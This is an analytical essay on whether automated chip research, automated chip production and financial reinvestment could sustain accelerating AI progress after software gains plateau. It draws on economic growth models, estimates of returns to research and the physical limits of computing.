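New chips also take time to make. Suppose manufacturing adds a year to each doubling in Ord's version. The first ten doublings then take about 14 years instead of four, and the pace settles at one doubling a year, only twice that of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Fast researchers could exceed that pace by fitting several doublings into each generation of chips, but they would then be designing much further ahead of what they had been able to test.

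### Returns to chip research

Chips have become harder to improve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that companies put 18 times as much research effort into chips in 2014 as in 1971, while transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate.

They measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment manufacturers, then dividing it by the average income of college-educated men in the same year. A company that spent $10 million when that average was $100,000 would count as having 100 researchers. For output, they assumed that transistor counts grew a steady 35% a year.

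An 18-fold increase in effort is less discouraging for the feedback loop than it sounds, because it is only about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled more than 21 times over the same period. Dividing the growth rate of transistor counts by that of research effort (35% by 6.8%) gives an r of about 5, far above the estimates for AI software, most of which are between 1 and 2. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.3. They explain that the productivity of chip research fell so quickly because companies increased their research so much, even though the underlying diminishing returns were mild.

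The result doesn't depend much on how research effort is measured. If companies' spending is weighted by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors, effort rose eightfold and r is about 7. With the broadest measure, effort rose 26-fold and r is about 4.6. However, some of the gains may have come from other fields, such as materials science, whose researchers aren't counted. And if Moore's law has slowed, as some argue, r has been lower recently.

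Diminishing returns this mild would barely slow Solomonoff's loop. If r is 5 and λ is 1, each doubling in Ord's version takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.7 years instead of four.

### How much can thinking alone achieve?

An r of 5 overstates what AI researchers could achieve just by thinking, because research spending pays for equipment and materials as well as salaries. When a semiconductor company doubled its research budget, it could hire more engineers and buy more test equipment for them, whereas automation would add engineering labor without adding equipment.

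Davidson and colleagues try to correct for this. They also start from an r of about 5, but theirs measures how much computing power a dollar buys. They lower it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the input to chip research. Then they double it to 6, because better chips let a company run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. They lower it again to about 4 because improvements get harder to find. They also allow for a further reduction because experts think chips are approaching the limits of current technology. They conclude that r is comfortably above 1 and put the chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 65%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

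The 60% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If r is 5 for all inputs together, thinking needs to be only a fifth of the input for its own r to reach 1. If r is 1.2, as in one of the estimates for software, thinking would need to be more than 80%.

A more serious problem is that multiplying r by thinking's share of the input works only if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. If σ is lower, a fixed amount of laboratory equipment limits chip research, just as a fixed stock of chips limits software research. If thinking is 60% of the input, unlimited AI labour could make chip research at most 2.5 times as fast when σ is 0.5 and 8.5 times as fast when σ is 0.7.

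Chip progress would still speed up after software slows, and it would take years to fall back to its original pace. If research effort rose 2.5-fold and stayed there, while improvements kept getting harder to find at the historical rate, chips would become about 100 times as good before progress returned to that pace. This would take about eight and a half years, compared with 13 at the pace of Moore's law, so AI would save several years without causing an explosion.

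Extra thinking by AI would probably help chip design more than manufacturing research. Engineers can test a new design in simulation before anyone makes the chip, so more thinking should improve designs a lot, although the simulations use compute. A new manufacturing process or lithography machine eventually has to work in a factory. AI could replace some physical experiments with better simulations, but it would need measurements from real materials to check them. Design work also has shorter delays, but the available manufacturing technology limits how much it can improve chips.

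### How much better could chips get?

In their essay on physical limits, Davidson and colleagues measure chip technology in operations per joule. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that chips could become about 200 times as efficient within the current paradigm (slightly more than two orders of magnitude). Different technology could bring the total improvement to six or more orders of magnitude before chips reach Landauer's limit.

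Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computers erase information all the time. If a chip adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 2 and 6 would give the same answer. The energy used to erase information is released as heat, and a computer at room temperature can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule.

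To convert this into a limit on chips, Davidson and colleagues consider an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one 8-bit number. It erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. A chip could then do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so they could become about three million times as efficient, an improvement of about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

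The allowance for intermediate steps may be too small, because a chip does arithmetic with many logic gates, and most of them discard information. If one operation erased 1,000 bits, chips could improve by only 4.5 more orders of magnitude. But Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, in which the computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Davidson and colleagues think reversible computing could conceivably raise the ceiling further.

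These limits apply to energy efficiency, while the estimates of r are based on transistor counts and cost. Chips could therefore keep getting cheaper to make after their energy efficiency stops improving. The energy limits matter most if electricity constrains how many chips companies can run.

An improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude is about 21 doublings, roughly as many as transistor counts went through between 1971 and 2014. But the current paradigm has room for fewer than eight doublings. If r started at 4 and fell linearly to zero at the current paradigm's limit, chip technology could sustain acceleration only until chips were about 50 times as efficient as today.

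Getting past that limit would take a new kind of computer. Solomonoff noted that computing had become steadily cheaper only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, and then integrated circuits. The next change would probably require new materials and new manufacturing machines, which take the longest to develop. Progress in chips could therefore also level off, after a gain of about two orders of magnitude, and resume years later.

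### What AI does in chip design today

So far, AI has contributed mainly to chip design. An early example is AlphaChip, a Google system that learns by trial and error how to arrange a chip's blocks. Google first published the method in 2020 and says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips, but other researchers have disputed whether it works better than conventional software.

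AI agents now do a wider range of design work, including writing the code that describes a chip's logic, testing it and fixing errors. The three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, all offer such agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Older programs that follow fixed rules check each proposal, so the agents get quick and reliable feedback, much as they do in ordinary programming.

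The companies claim very large gains. In June, Cadence said its agent had reached Level 5, the highest on its autonomy scale. Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* repeats the companies' claim that the agent makes one kind of testing at Nvidia more than 40 times as fast, cutting a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. A Cadence executive described the demonstration more modestly to Tom's Hardware, as "bounded Level 5 in one domain". The chairman of Empyrean, another design software company, says its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one.

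In September, Synopsys announced a platform with seven specialised agents and plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys says human engineers must always stay involved.

None of these speed-ups was measured independently. Tom's Hardware points out that they all come from the companies or their customers, often for different tasks and against different baselines. AMD, the only evaluator Synopsys named in July, endorsed the product without providing an analysis.

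Even a real 40-fold speedup in testing would have a limited effect on the whole loop. If a chip took two years to design and testing took half of that time, the new tools would cut the total to just over a year. Factories would still take as long to make the chips. Faster testing would lead to more powerful chips only if engineers used the time saved to try better designs. Cadence says its customers are doing this, but shorter testing times don't show how much their chips have improved.

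There is much less evidence about manufacturing. *AI-agenter tar hand om chipprojektet* (etn.se) reports that Synopsys and Intel are working together on AI-driven design tools for 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process. These tools help engineers design chips for 14A, not develop the process itself.

AI might have a large effect without taking over most hardware research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes explosive within six years.

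## What would automated chip production add?

A company that can't get better software or better chips can still get more compute by running more chips. In the chip production feedback loop, AI and robots would make those chips.

### Machines that build machines

Research gets harder partly because researchers can't make the same discovery twice, whereas a factory can keep making the same product. Davidson and colleagues reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, with no new ideas needed.

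A model in Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, shows how such a stock grows. With slightly different symbols, it reads

growth rate of K = s × m − δ

When machines build more machines, the stock's yearly growth rate is the number of machines each one can build in a year, multiplied by the share of output that goes into new machines, minus the share of the stock that wears out. If each machine can build one more a year, half of the output goes into new machines and a tenth of the stock wears out, the stock grows 40% a year, and 1,000 machines become about 29,000 in ten years. The growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so a million machines grow by the same percentage each year as a thousand.

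Pure copying gives steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. Its r is exactly 1, because doubling the machines only doubles their output. Acceleration requires an r above 1, which probably takes new ideas as well as more machines. Davidson and colleagues expect r to be above 1 because more robots would probably also lead to better robot technology. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but they note that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance that the chip production loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 80%.

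### When one step still needs people

Suppose human technicians have to finish every machine in the example, and there are only enough technicians to finish 10,000 a year. Starting from 1,000, the stock still grows 40% a year for about nine years, until it reaches 20,000. After that, the machines could build more than the technicians can finish, so the stock grows by 8,000 in the next year and by less each year after that. It levels off at 100,000, when 10,000 machines wear out each year, which is as many as the technicians can finish.

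Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks a step that still needs people would matter less than it seems, because automation frees people from their other work. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

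Retraining workers from other jobs works for tasks that most people can learn, but it is less convincing for chipmaking, which depends on specialists with years of training. A former lorry driver couldn't quickly learn to install a lithography machine. AI might shorten the training by telling people what to do at each step. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe human labour directed by AI as the first of three phases of an industrial explosion.

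Scarce land, minerals or energy would slow the loop more gradually. Trammell and Korinek assume that a fixed natural resource receives 5% of all income, slightly more than natural resources do today, and that machines can partly substitute for the resource. Doubling the number of machines then multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. Once there are a thousand times as many machines, each produces about 71% as much as at the start, and growth in the example has fallen from 40% to about 25% a year.

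Without new technology, the fixed resource eventually stops growth altogether. With it, the economy settles at

long-run growth rate = growth rate of technology ÷ income share of inputs that can't be increased

Today those inputs include human labour, and their share is about two thirds. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 1.5%. Once machines do all the work, only natural resources remain, with a share of 5%, and the same 1% improvement gives 20% growth.

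The formula holds only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource is 1. If it is lower, the resource eventually stops growth, just as a fixed stock of chips could stop software progress. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They point out that the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so getting more of them mainly takes energy for mining and refining.

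### Revenue that pays for chips

The financial loop, in which AI companies spend their revenue on more chips and so earn more, is already running. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the leading companies' compute is growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, while the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. Revenue could rise much further, according to the article, because a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a skilled office worker.

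When manufacturers can't keep up with demand, extra revenue raises chip prices more than chip output. Machines that copy themselves would add to manufacturing capacity directly.

A software plateau could also weaken the financial loop. Revenue has probably outpaced compute partly because better software made each chip more useful. Once software stopped improving, new chips would still run more copies of the same AI and train larger models, but each might earn less than the last. 80,000 Hours expects that, without robots, an extra AI chip would eventually earn less than it cost, because people would have no use for more thinking that couldn't be acted on in the physical world.

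The inputs to chip production also expand at different speeds. Investors can provide money within months, and manufacturers can switch some production lines from phone chips to AI chips. After that, more AI chips require new factories, which take years to build. AI processors also need high-speed memory made in other factories, so a shortage of either holds up the finished system. Power plants and grid connections can take years too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth of investment, hardware and energy use will probably continue until 2030, but lists the supply of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

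Factories are probably a tighter limit than the world's total electricity supply for now. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of global electricity, so data centres could still take a much larger share from other users. But a company may be unable to get enough power where it wants to build.

AI can take only so much from the rest of the economy. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, or fewer than six doublings. If electricity use also rose 50-fold, AI would need 5–15% of the world's 2025 supply. The financial loop could therefore run for several more years even if the economy barely grew. It could continue for much longer only if the rest of the economy also grew quickly, which automated production could make possible.

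### Automating production or automating research?

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth even if people still did all the research. The effect of automating only research is less certain. Growth could accelerate if many automated researchers can usefully work at once, or stay bounded if other constraints on research remain.

This result holds even if sectors such as hospitals and schools still need staff, because the stock of machines grows quickly once machines can build more machines without human labour. Trammell and Korinek also show that production could become fully automated without any improvement in robots, because rising wages make machines that were once too expensive cheaper than people. If machines that do all the work can be built at any cost, a software plateau might delay the production loop by decades but wouldn't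 rule it out.

GATE covers a wider loop, in which investment pays for chips, chip factories and research on hardware and software. The resulting compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. Those workers raise economic output, part of which funds the next round of investment. During automation, the model's economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as the historical average of about 3% a year.

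Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth speeds up in the model. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. They then added three factors that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. The economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and grew explosively around full automation.

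The model is much less reliable on timing. Its default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that the economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. One likely reason is that in GATE, software alone can do every human task, including physical ones, so nobody has to build robots. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), adds that the model doesn't fully capture limits on electricity and advanced chip manufacturing. It represents them roughly, by making compute more expensive when companies expand it quickly. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including that progress would raise growth.

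The paper also notes that in models based only on accumulating machines, the growth rate often levels off after full automation. The economy then keeps expanding at a fast but constant rate, just as the stock of machines does when r is exactly 1.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, and that a larger economy could then reinvest its output and grow faster. They estimate that private and public research together produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings produced about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

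They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone. The rest involve things like handling tissue samples or using laboratory equipment. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many more routine jobs.

But AI research needs much less physical work than medicine, and AI companies pay high salaries for it, which gives them another reason to automate it early, even if other work is worth more in total. The 20% figure is an average over the whole economy, and returns to chip research have been far higher. The figure also comes from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if that number rose a thousandfold.

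These replies are more about which feedback loop comes first than about what happens if software progress stalls. Erdil and Barnett expect a software explosion to run short of compute for experiments. They say AI could then speed up the supply of new chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in many other industries. Their argument is therefore stronger as a prediction of what follows a plateau than as a reason to rule out a software explosion before it.

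### How quickly could robots and factories double?

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow from government tables that record what each of 402 US industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the steel bought by machinery makers. He combines these purchases with the equipment and buildings each industry uses, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He estimates that with 2017 production methods, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

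The present economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Robots would solve the labour shortage fairly cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would not slow significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, because they make up a small part of total output.

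But it would take years to reach this pace, because the present economy produces too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Converting existing factories could speed up the transition. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots instead.

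An automated economy could double in a year while its supply of the most advanced chips took longer to double. The US data divide the economy into 402 industries, which is still too few to separate the most advanced chips from ordinary ones. The data also contain little information about what it takes to build more of ASML's lithography machines, because ASML assembles them mainly in the Netherlands.

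New technology could make doublings much faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They describe a first phase of AI-directed human labour, a second of machines that reproduce without people, and a third of manufacturing with atomic precision. 80,000 Hours mentions that fruit flies can reproduce a brain and a tiny "robot" body in about a week. This shows that physics allows such speeds, but flies grow from food that other organisms have already made. A chip factory needs extremely pure materials and thousands of specialised parts.

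Doubling every year would be slower than the recent growth of AI compute, which has increased 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. That growth comes from better chips and from AI's rising share of the economy. Automated production might not speed up compute growth at first, but it would let compute keep growing after AI's share of the economy could no longer rise.

### Limits on Earth and beyond

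Davidson and colleagues use the energy available to run chips to estimate how far chip production could grow. They assume that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude. They hold the energy efficiency of chips constant, so more efficient chips would raise the estimate. They also assume that energy would limit growth before materials do.

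The 3,000-fold increase is very ambitious. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries a little over 5,000 times as much energy as people use, so reaching Davidson and colleagues' limit would require capturing more than half of it, including over the oceans. Ordinary solar panels convert about a fifth of the light they receive. If they covered 1% of the Earth's surface, about half the area of the United States, they would supply roughly ten times today's energy use. Chip production could then grow about a thousandfold. AI's share of electricity has presumably risen since early 2025, which leaves less room for growth.

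The table shows how long it would take to grow 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, if each estimated pace lasted.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Robots under $10,000 in a standard growth model (80,000 Hours) | 2.6 years | 48 years |
| Full automation without fossil fuels (Binder) | about 2 years | about 36 years |
| Full automation, half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months | 30 years |
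| Full automation, all output reinvested (Binder) | about 1 year | about 18 years |
| Fastest case under discussion (Davidson and MacAskill) | 1 week | about 4 months |

The row without fossil fuels matters because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace it would greatly damage the climate. Binder expects minerals to be a smaller problem, since mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would barely slow growth.

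Solar power in space could raise energy capture by about another billionfold, or 30 more doublings, if machines could collect all the energy the Sun emits, almost none of which reaches the Earth. The machines would have to build most of the collectors and chips away from the Earth, where nobody has yet run a sizeable factory.

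## Can the loops together accelerate when software alone cannot?

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still strengthen another. Better software gives chip researchers more AI labour, and better chips run more of the AI systems that work on software. Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study these links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They model an "innovation network", in which progress in one research field speeds up research in others.

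### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest version has only two technologies, software (S) and hardware (H). Leaving out constants, their growth rates are

growth rate of S = H^(φS) ÷ S^(βS)

growth rate of H = S^(φH) ÷ H^(βH)

As before, each β measures how quickly a technology gets harder to improve. The new exponents, φ (phi), measure the spillovers: φS is how much better hardware helps software research, and φH is how much better software helps hardware research. If both βs are positive, neither technology can keep accelerating while the other stands still. Together they explode if the spillovers outweigh the diminishing returns:

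βS × βH < φS × φH

Suppose βS is 1, βH is 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.8. If hardware doubles, software research speeds up, and software can gain 0.8 doublings before rising difficulty returns its growth rate to where it was. By the same reasoning, those 0.8 doublings of software lead to 1.28 doublings of hardware. Since 1.28 is more than the one doubling we started with, each round of the loop is larger than the last. With spillovers of 0.6, one doubling of hardware would lead to only 0.72 more, and progress would fade.

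Because the condition multiplies the exponents, good returns in hardware can make up for poor returns in software. But this works only while software keeps improving. If software reached a ceiling in this two-technology model, the loop would break and hardware progress would slow too. Any later acceleration would need feedback that doesn't pass through software.

### Four sectors and one condition

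The full model has such feedback. It adds research on all other technology and the production of goods and services, and AI can do part of the work in every sector. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips. With numbers from past research, growth becomes explosive if

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. The sectors are software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (A) and production (Y).

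The left side measures how much a gain in AI labour feeds back into AI labour. If AI does a tenth of hardware research, a 1% increase in AI labour raises hardware research effort by 0.1%. Since r for hardware is about 5, computing power per dollar eventually rises by 0.5%, and the same budget runs 0.5% more AI labour. The software term works the same way, with an r of 1. General research and production raise output, part of which buys more chips. General research has a small coefficient because r for the whole economy is about 0.3. If the four effects add up to more than the original 1%, growth accelerates.

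The table gives the share of tasks that AI would have to do to reach the threshold.

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| General research only | not enough even at 100% |
| Production only | about 100% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |

Full automation of production brings the sum to exactly 1. This fits the earlier result that machines which only copy themselves grow in number at a steady rate.

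The threshold for software assumes that r is 1, which is near the lower end of the direct estimates for AI. If r were 1.4, automating 71% of software research would be enough. If r were 0.5, even automating all software research would not be enough, but AI would need to do only 10% of hardware research as well. So in this model, the loops can accelerate together when software alone cannot, even if hardware contributes little.

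*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds that growth rises steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13% makes growth explosive. The column also says that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task, but the coefficients in the condition imply a ratio of five to one. The ratio is close to ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

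### What remains after a software plateau

The same condition can be applied to a software plateau, although the calculations that follow are an extension of the model and not results from the paper. If software has reached a ceiling, its term disappears and the condition becomes

5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Suppose AI does 10% of hardware research, 20% of general research and 20% of production. The sum is 0.81, so growth doesn't explode. If AI instead does 15% of hardware research and the other shares stay the same, the sum is 1.06 and growth does explode. The threshold is just under 14% of hardware research.

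Below the threshold, the loops still amplify growth from outside sources, such as a larger workforce or a rising share of income spent on chips. Each 1% of outside growth leads to a further 0.81%, then 81% of that, and so on, for a total of about 5%. AI labour could therefore grow about five times as fast as it would from outside sources alone, though growth would fade once those sources stopped growing.

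The result depends heavily on r for hardware, which Forethought lowers from 5 to 3 to count only thinking. At an r of 3, AI would need to do 33% of hardware research for that automation alone to cause acceleration, and at 2.5 it would need to do 40%. If AI also does 20% of general research and production, the threshold for hardware research is just under 14% at an r of 5 and about 28% at 2.5.

The sum also depends on why software progress plateaued. If returns to software research have fallen but software can still improve, the software term is smaller but not zero. With full automation and an r of 0.3, it adds 0.3. If progress stalled because researchers lack compute for experiments, new chips let it resume. With an r of 1, each doubling of physical compute then brings another doubling of software efficiency, so every hardware gain counts twice. The table shows the sum in each case, with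 AI doing 20% of general research and 20% of production.

| Cause of the software plateau | AI does 5% of hardware research | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software has reached a ceiling | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Returns have faded (r = 0.3) | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Compute for experiments is short (r = 1) | 1.11 | 1.61 | 2.11 |

Renewed acceleration is therefore most likely after a plateau caused by a shortage of compute and least likely after one caused by a ceiling. But the last row is optimistic because it depends on the assumption that extra chips allow more useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, extra chips don't do this if the company's main training run grows as fast as its supply of chips.

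If software progress leveled off because there was too little human labor for the tasks AI couldn't do, it would at first look as if it had hit a ceiling. Software's contribution would recover only if AI learned to do those tasks, and more compute might or might not help with that.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

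In this case the sum is about 1.33, of which software supplies 1 and the other sectors 0.33. If software reached a ceiling before the six years were up, the sum would drop to 0.33 and acceleration would end. To restore it with the other shares unchanged, AI would have to do about 18% of hardware research. The simulation therefore shows that a little automation elsewhere can help a software loop that is almost strong enough, but not that hardware could sustain acceleration by itself after software reaches a ceiling.

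But the combined loops could keep accelerating even as returns to software research fall. With 5% automation elsewhere, r for software could fall to 0.67 before growth stopped accelerating. If AI did 10% of hardware research and 20% of general research and production, r could fall to 0.19. This could make a big difference if returns decline gradually. In the earlier example, r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at a ceiling 13 orders of magnitude away, so software alone stops accelerating after 2.2 orders of magnitude of improvement. With 5% automation elsewhere, the combined loops could keep accelerating until software had improved by 5.7 orders of magnitude.

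These figures depend on hardware responding quickly enough to help. If software improved by a factor of 100 within a few months, factories would hardly have started making the better chips by then. Software progress would slow first, and acceleration could resume only after the new chips arrived.

### When AI labour stops mattering

The condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Under this assumption, each extra 1% of AI labour speeds up progress by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is. Even if AI did 15% of hardware research tasks a billion times over and people did the other 85% no faster than before, more AI labour would still speed up progress.

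Suppose chip design makes up 30% of hardware research and testing makes up half of chip design. An AI system that took over all the testing would raise fH to 15%, enough to pass the threshold in the plateau example. But once tests took almost no time, engineers would gain little from speeding them up further.

An elasticity below 1 weakens every term in the condition, an effect that Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening" in their column. In the plateau example, with 15% of hardware research and 20% of general research and production automated, acceleration has stopped by the time AI labour has grown tenfold if no new tasks are automated. The sum falls from 1.06 to 0.70 if σ is 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range for AI research, and to 0.12 if σ is 0.5.

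Automating more tasks can offset this. If σ is 0.5, the share of hardware research that AI does would have to rise from 15% to 36% as AI labour grew tenfold, to 64% after a second tenfold increase, and to 85% after a third. If σ is 0.83, the share would have to rise only from 15% to 21% during the first tenfold increase. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth still occurs despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues read this as showing that fast automation of both software and hardware research could "in principle" trigger an intelligence explosion.

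With bottlenecks, AI has to keep taking over new tasks for acceleration to continue, even past a threshold such as 13% or 20%. A software plateau could interrupt this process. Suppose AI systems stopped getting more capable when their software stopped improving, and new chips only ran more copies of them. The number of AI workers would grow, but they would still be unable to do the remaining tasks. This problem could be solved if larger training runs on the new chips produced systems that could do those tasks, or if better robots could do them.

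### A slower explosion

Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a much slower result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by treating tasks as complements from the beginning. They call tasks "weak links" because total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest one.

They first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth in the US private business sector. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. (Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.) The gain came mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at a given task grew at least three percentage points a year faster.

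Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, including the research that leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector, economic growth keeps accelerating for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes in their model, but only once the last weak links have been automated, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

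The gap between six years and more than three decades comes partly from the elasticity and partly from the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base that pace on history even in their fast case, so the explosion could come sooner if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier computers did. Their historical measurements are also uncertain. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change.

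Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the general conclusion that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated, which is far more than the 13% from Davidson and colleagues. The two positions are closer than they look, because Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks important and present the 13% as a result that excludes them. The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks. There is very little evidence on that for hardware research, which includes physical experiments and work on manufacturing equipment.

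### From output to working chips

The model also assumes that money becomes computing power immediately, with no delay for building factories. Suppose instead that each round of feedback takes two years, because new chips and factories take time, and multiplies the growth rate by the sum in the condition. The growth rate would then take about 25 years to double with a sum of 1.06, and about five years with a sum of 1.33. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that if the feedback is only just strong enough, many decades could pass before output diverges.

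Ord shows that an actual singularity would also need generation times to shrink towards zero. As long as the loop depends on new factories, the time needed to build them sets a minimum on generation times. Growth could still accelerate under this limit if the sum is above 1, but the six-year date could not be taken literally.

Chip shortages would weaken the economic loop as well as delay it. If half of any increase in chip spending only raised chip prices, general research and production would contribute half as much to AI labour. In the plateau example with 15% of hardware research automated, the sum would then fall from 1.06 to 0.90, and AI would have to do 17% of hardware research for the sum to reach the threshold again.

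Leaving out training compute could push the result either way. The condition counts the AI labour that chips can run, but AI companies also use chips to train models and test ideas. If training took a growing share of the chips, a smaller share would be left to run AI workers. But larger training runs produce more capable AI even with unchanged software. Suppose doubling the stock of chips let a company run twice as many AI workers and also made each worth two of the old ones. The hardware loops would then be twice as strong as in the condition, and the example with 10% of hardware research automated would have a sum of 1.61 instead of 0.81. It is uncertain whether training on more compute would add that much, especially if training data were running out.

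The condition also leaves out physical limits. In the plateau example with 15% automation, r for hardware must stay above about 4.6 for acceleration to continue, which leaves almost no room for diminishing returns to get worse. If r started at 5 and fell steadily to zero at the current paradigm's limit of about 200-fold improvement, acceleration would end once chips were 1.5 times as good. If AI did half of hardware research, acceleration could continue until chips were about 46 times as good. A sum that barely exceeds 1 at the start is therefore little reason to expect a long acceleration.

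The innovation network also leaves out Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. That limit could matter more for hardware than for software if engineers have to wait for factories to test each version of a new process.

Finally, the condition shows what would follow if AI did 15% of hardware research, but not when AI will do that much. The share is already hard to measure today, because it has to cover all research tasks, weighted by how much each contributes to progress. Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility" and say that human tasks, limits on building compute and the pace of automation would determine whether the growth happens and how fast.

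### Forethought's odds

Besides its odds for the single loops, Forethought gives rough odds that the loops could sustain acceleration in combination, again leaving aside human obstacles.

| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
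| All three | about 90% |

The figures for the combinations are higher than those for any single loop in them, but lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one loop could sustain acceleration would be about 83% for software and chip technology, and about 97% for all three loops. Lower figures make sense if the same facts would weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra thinking contributed less to research than expected, both software and chip progress would be slower.

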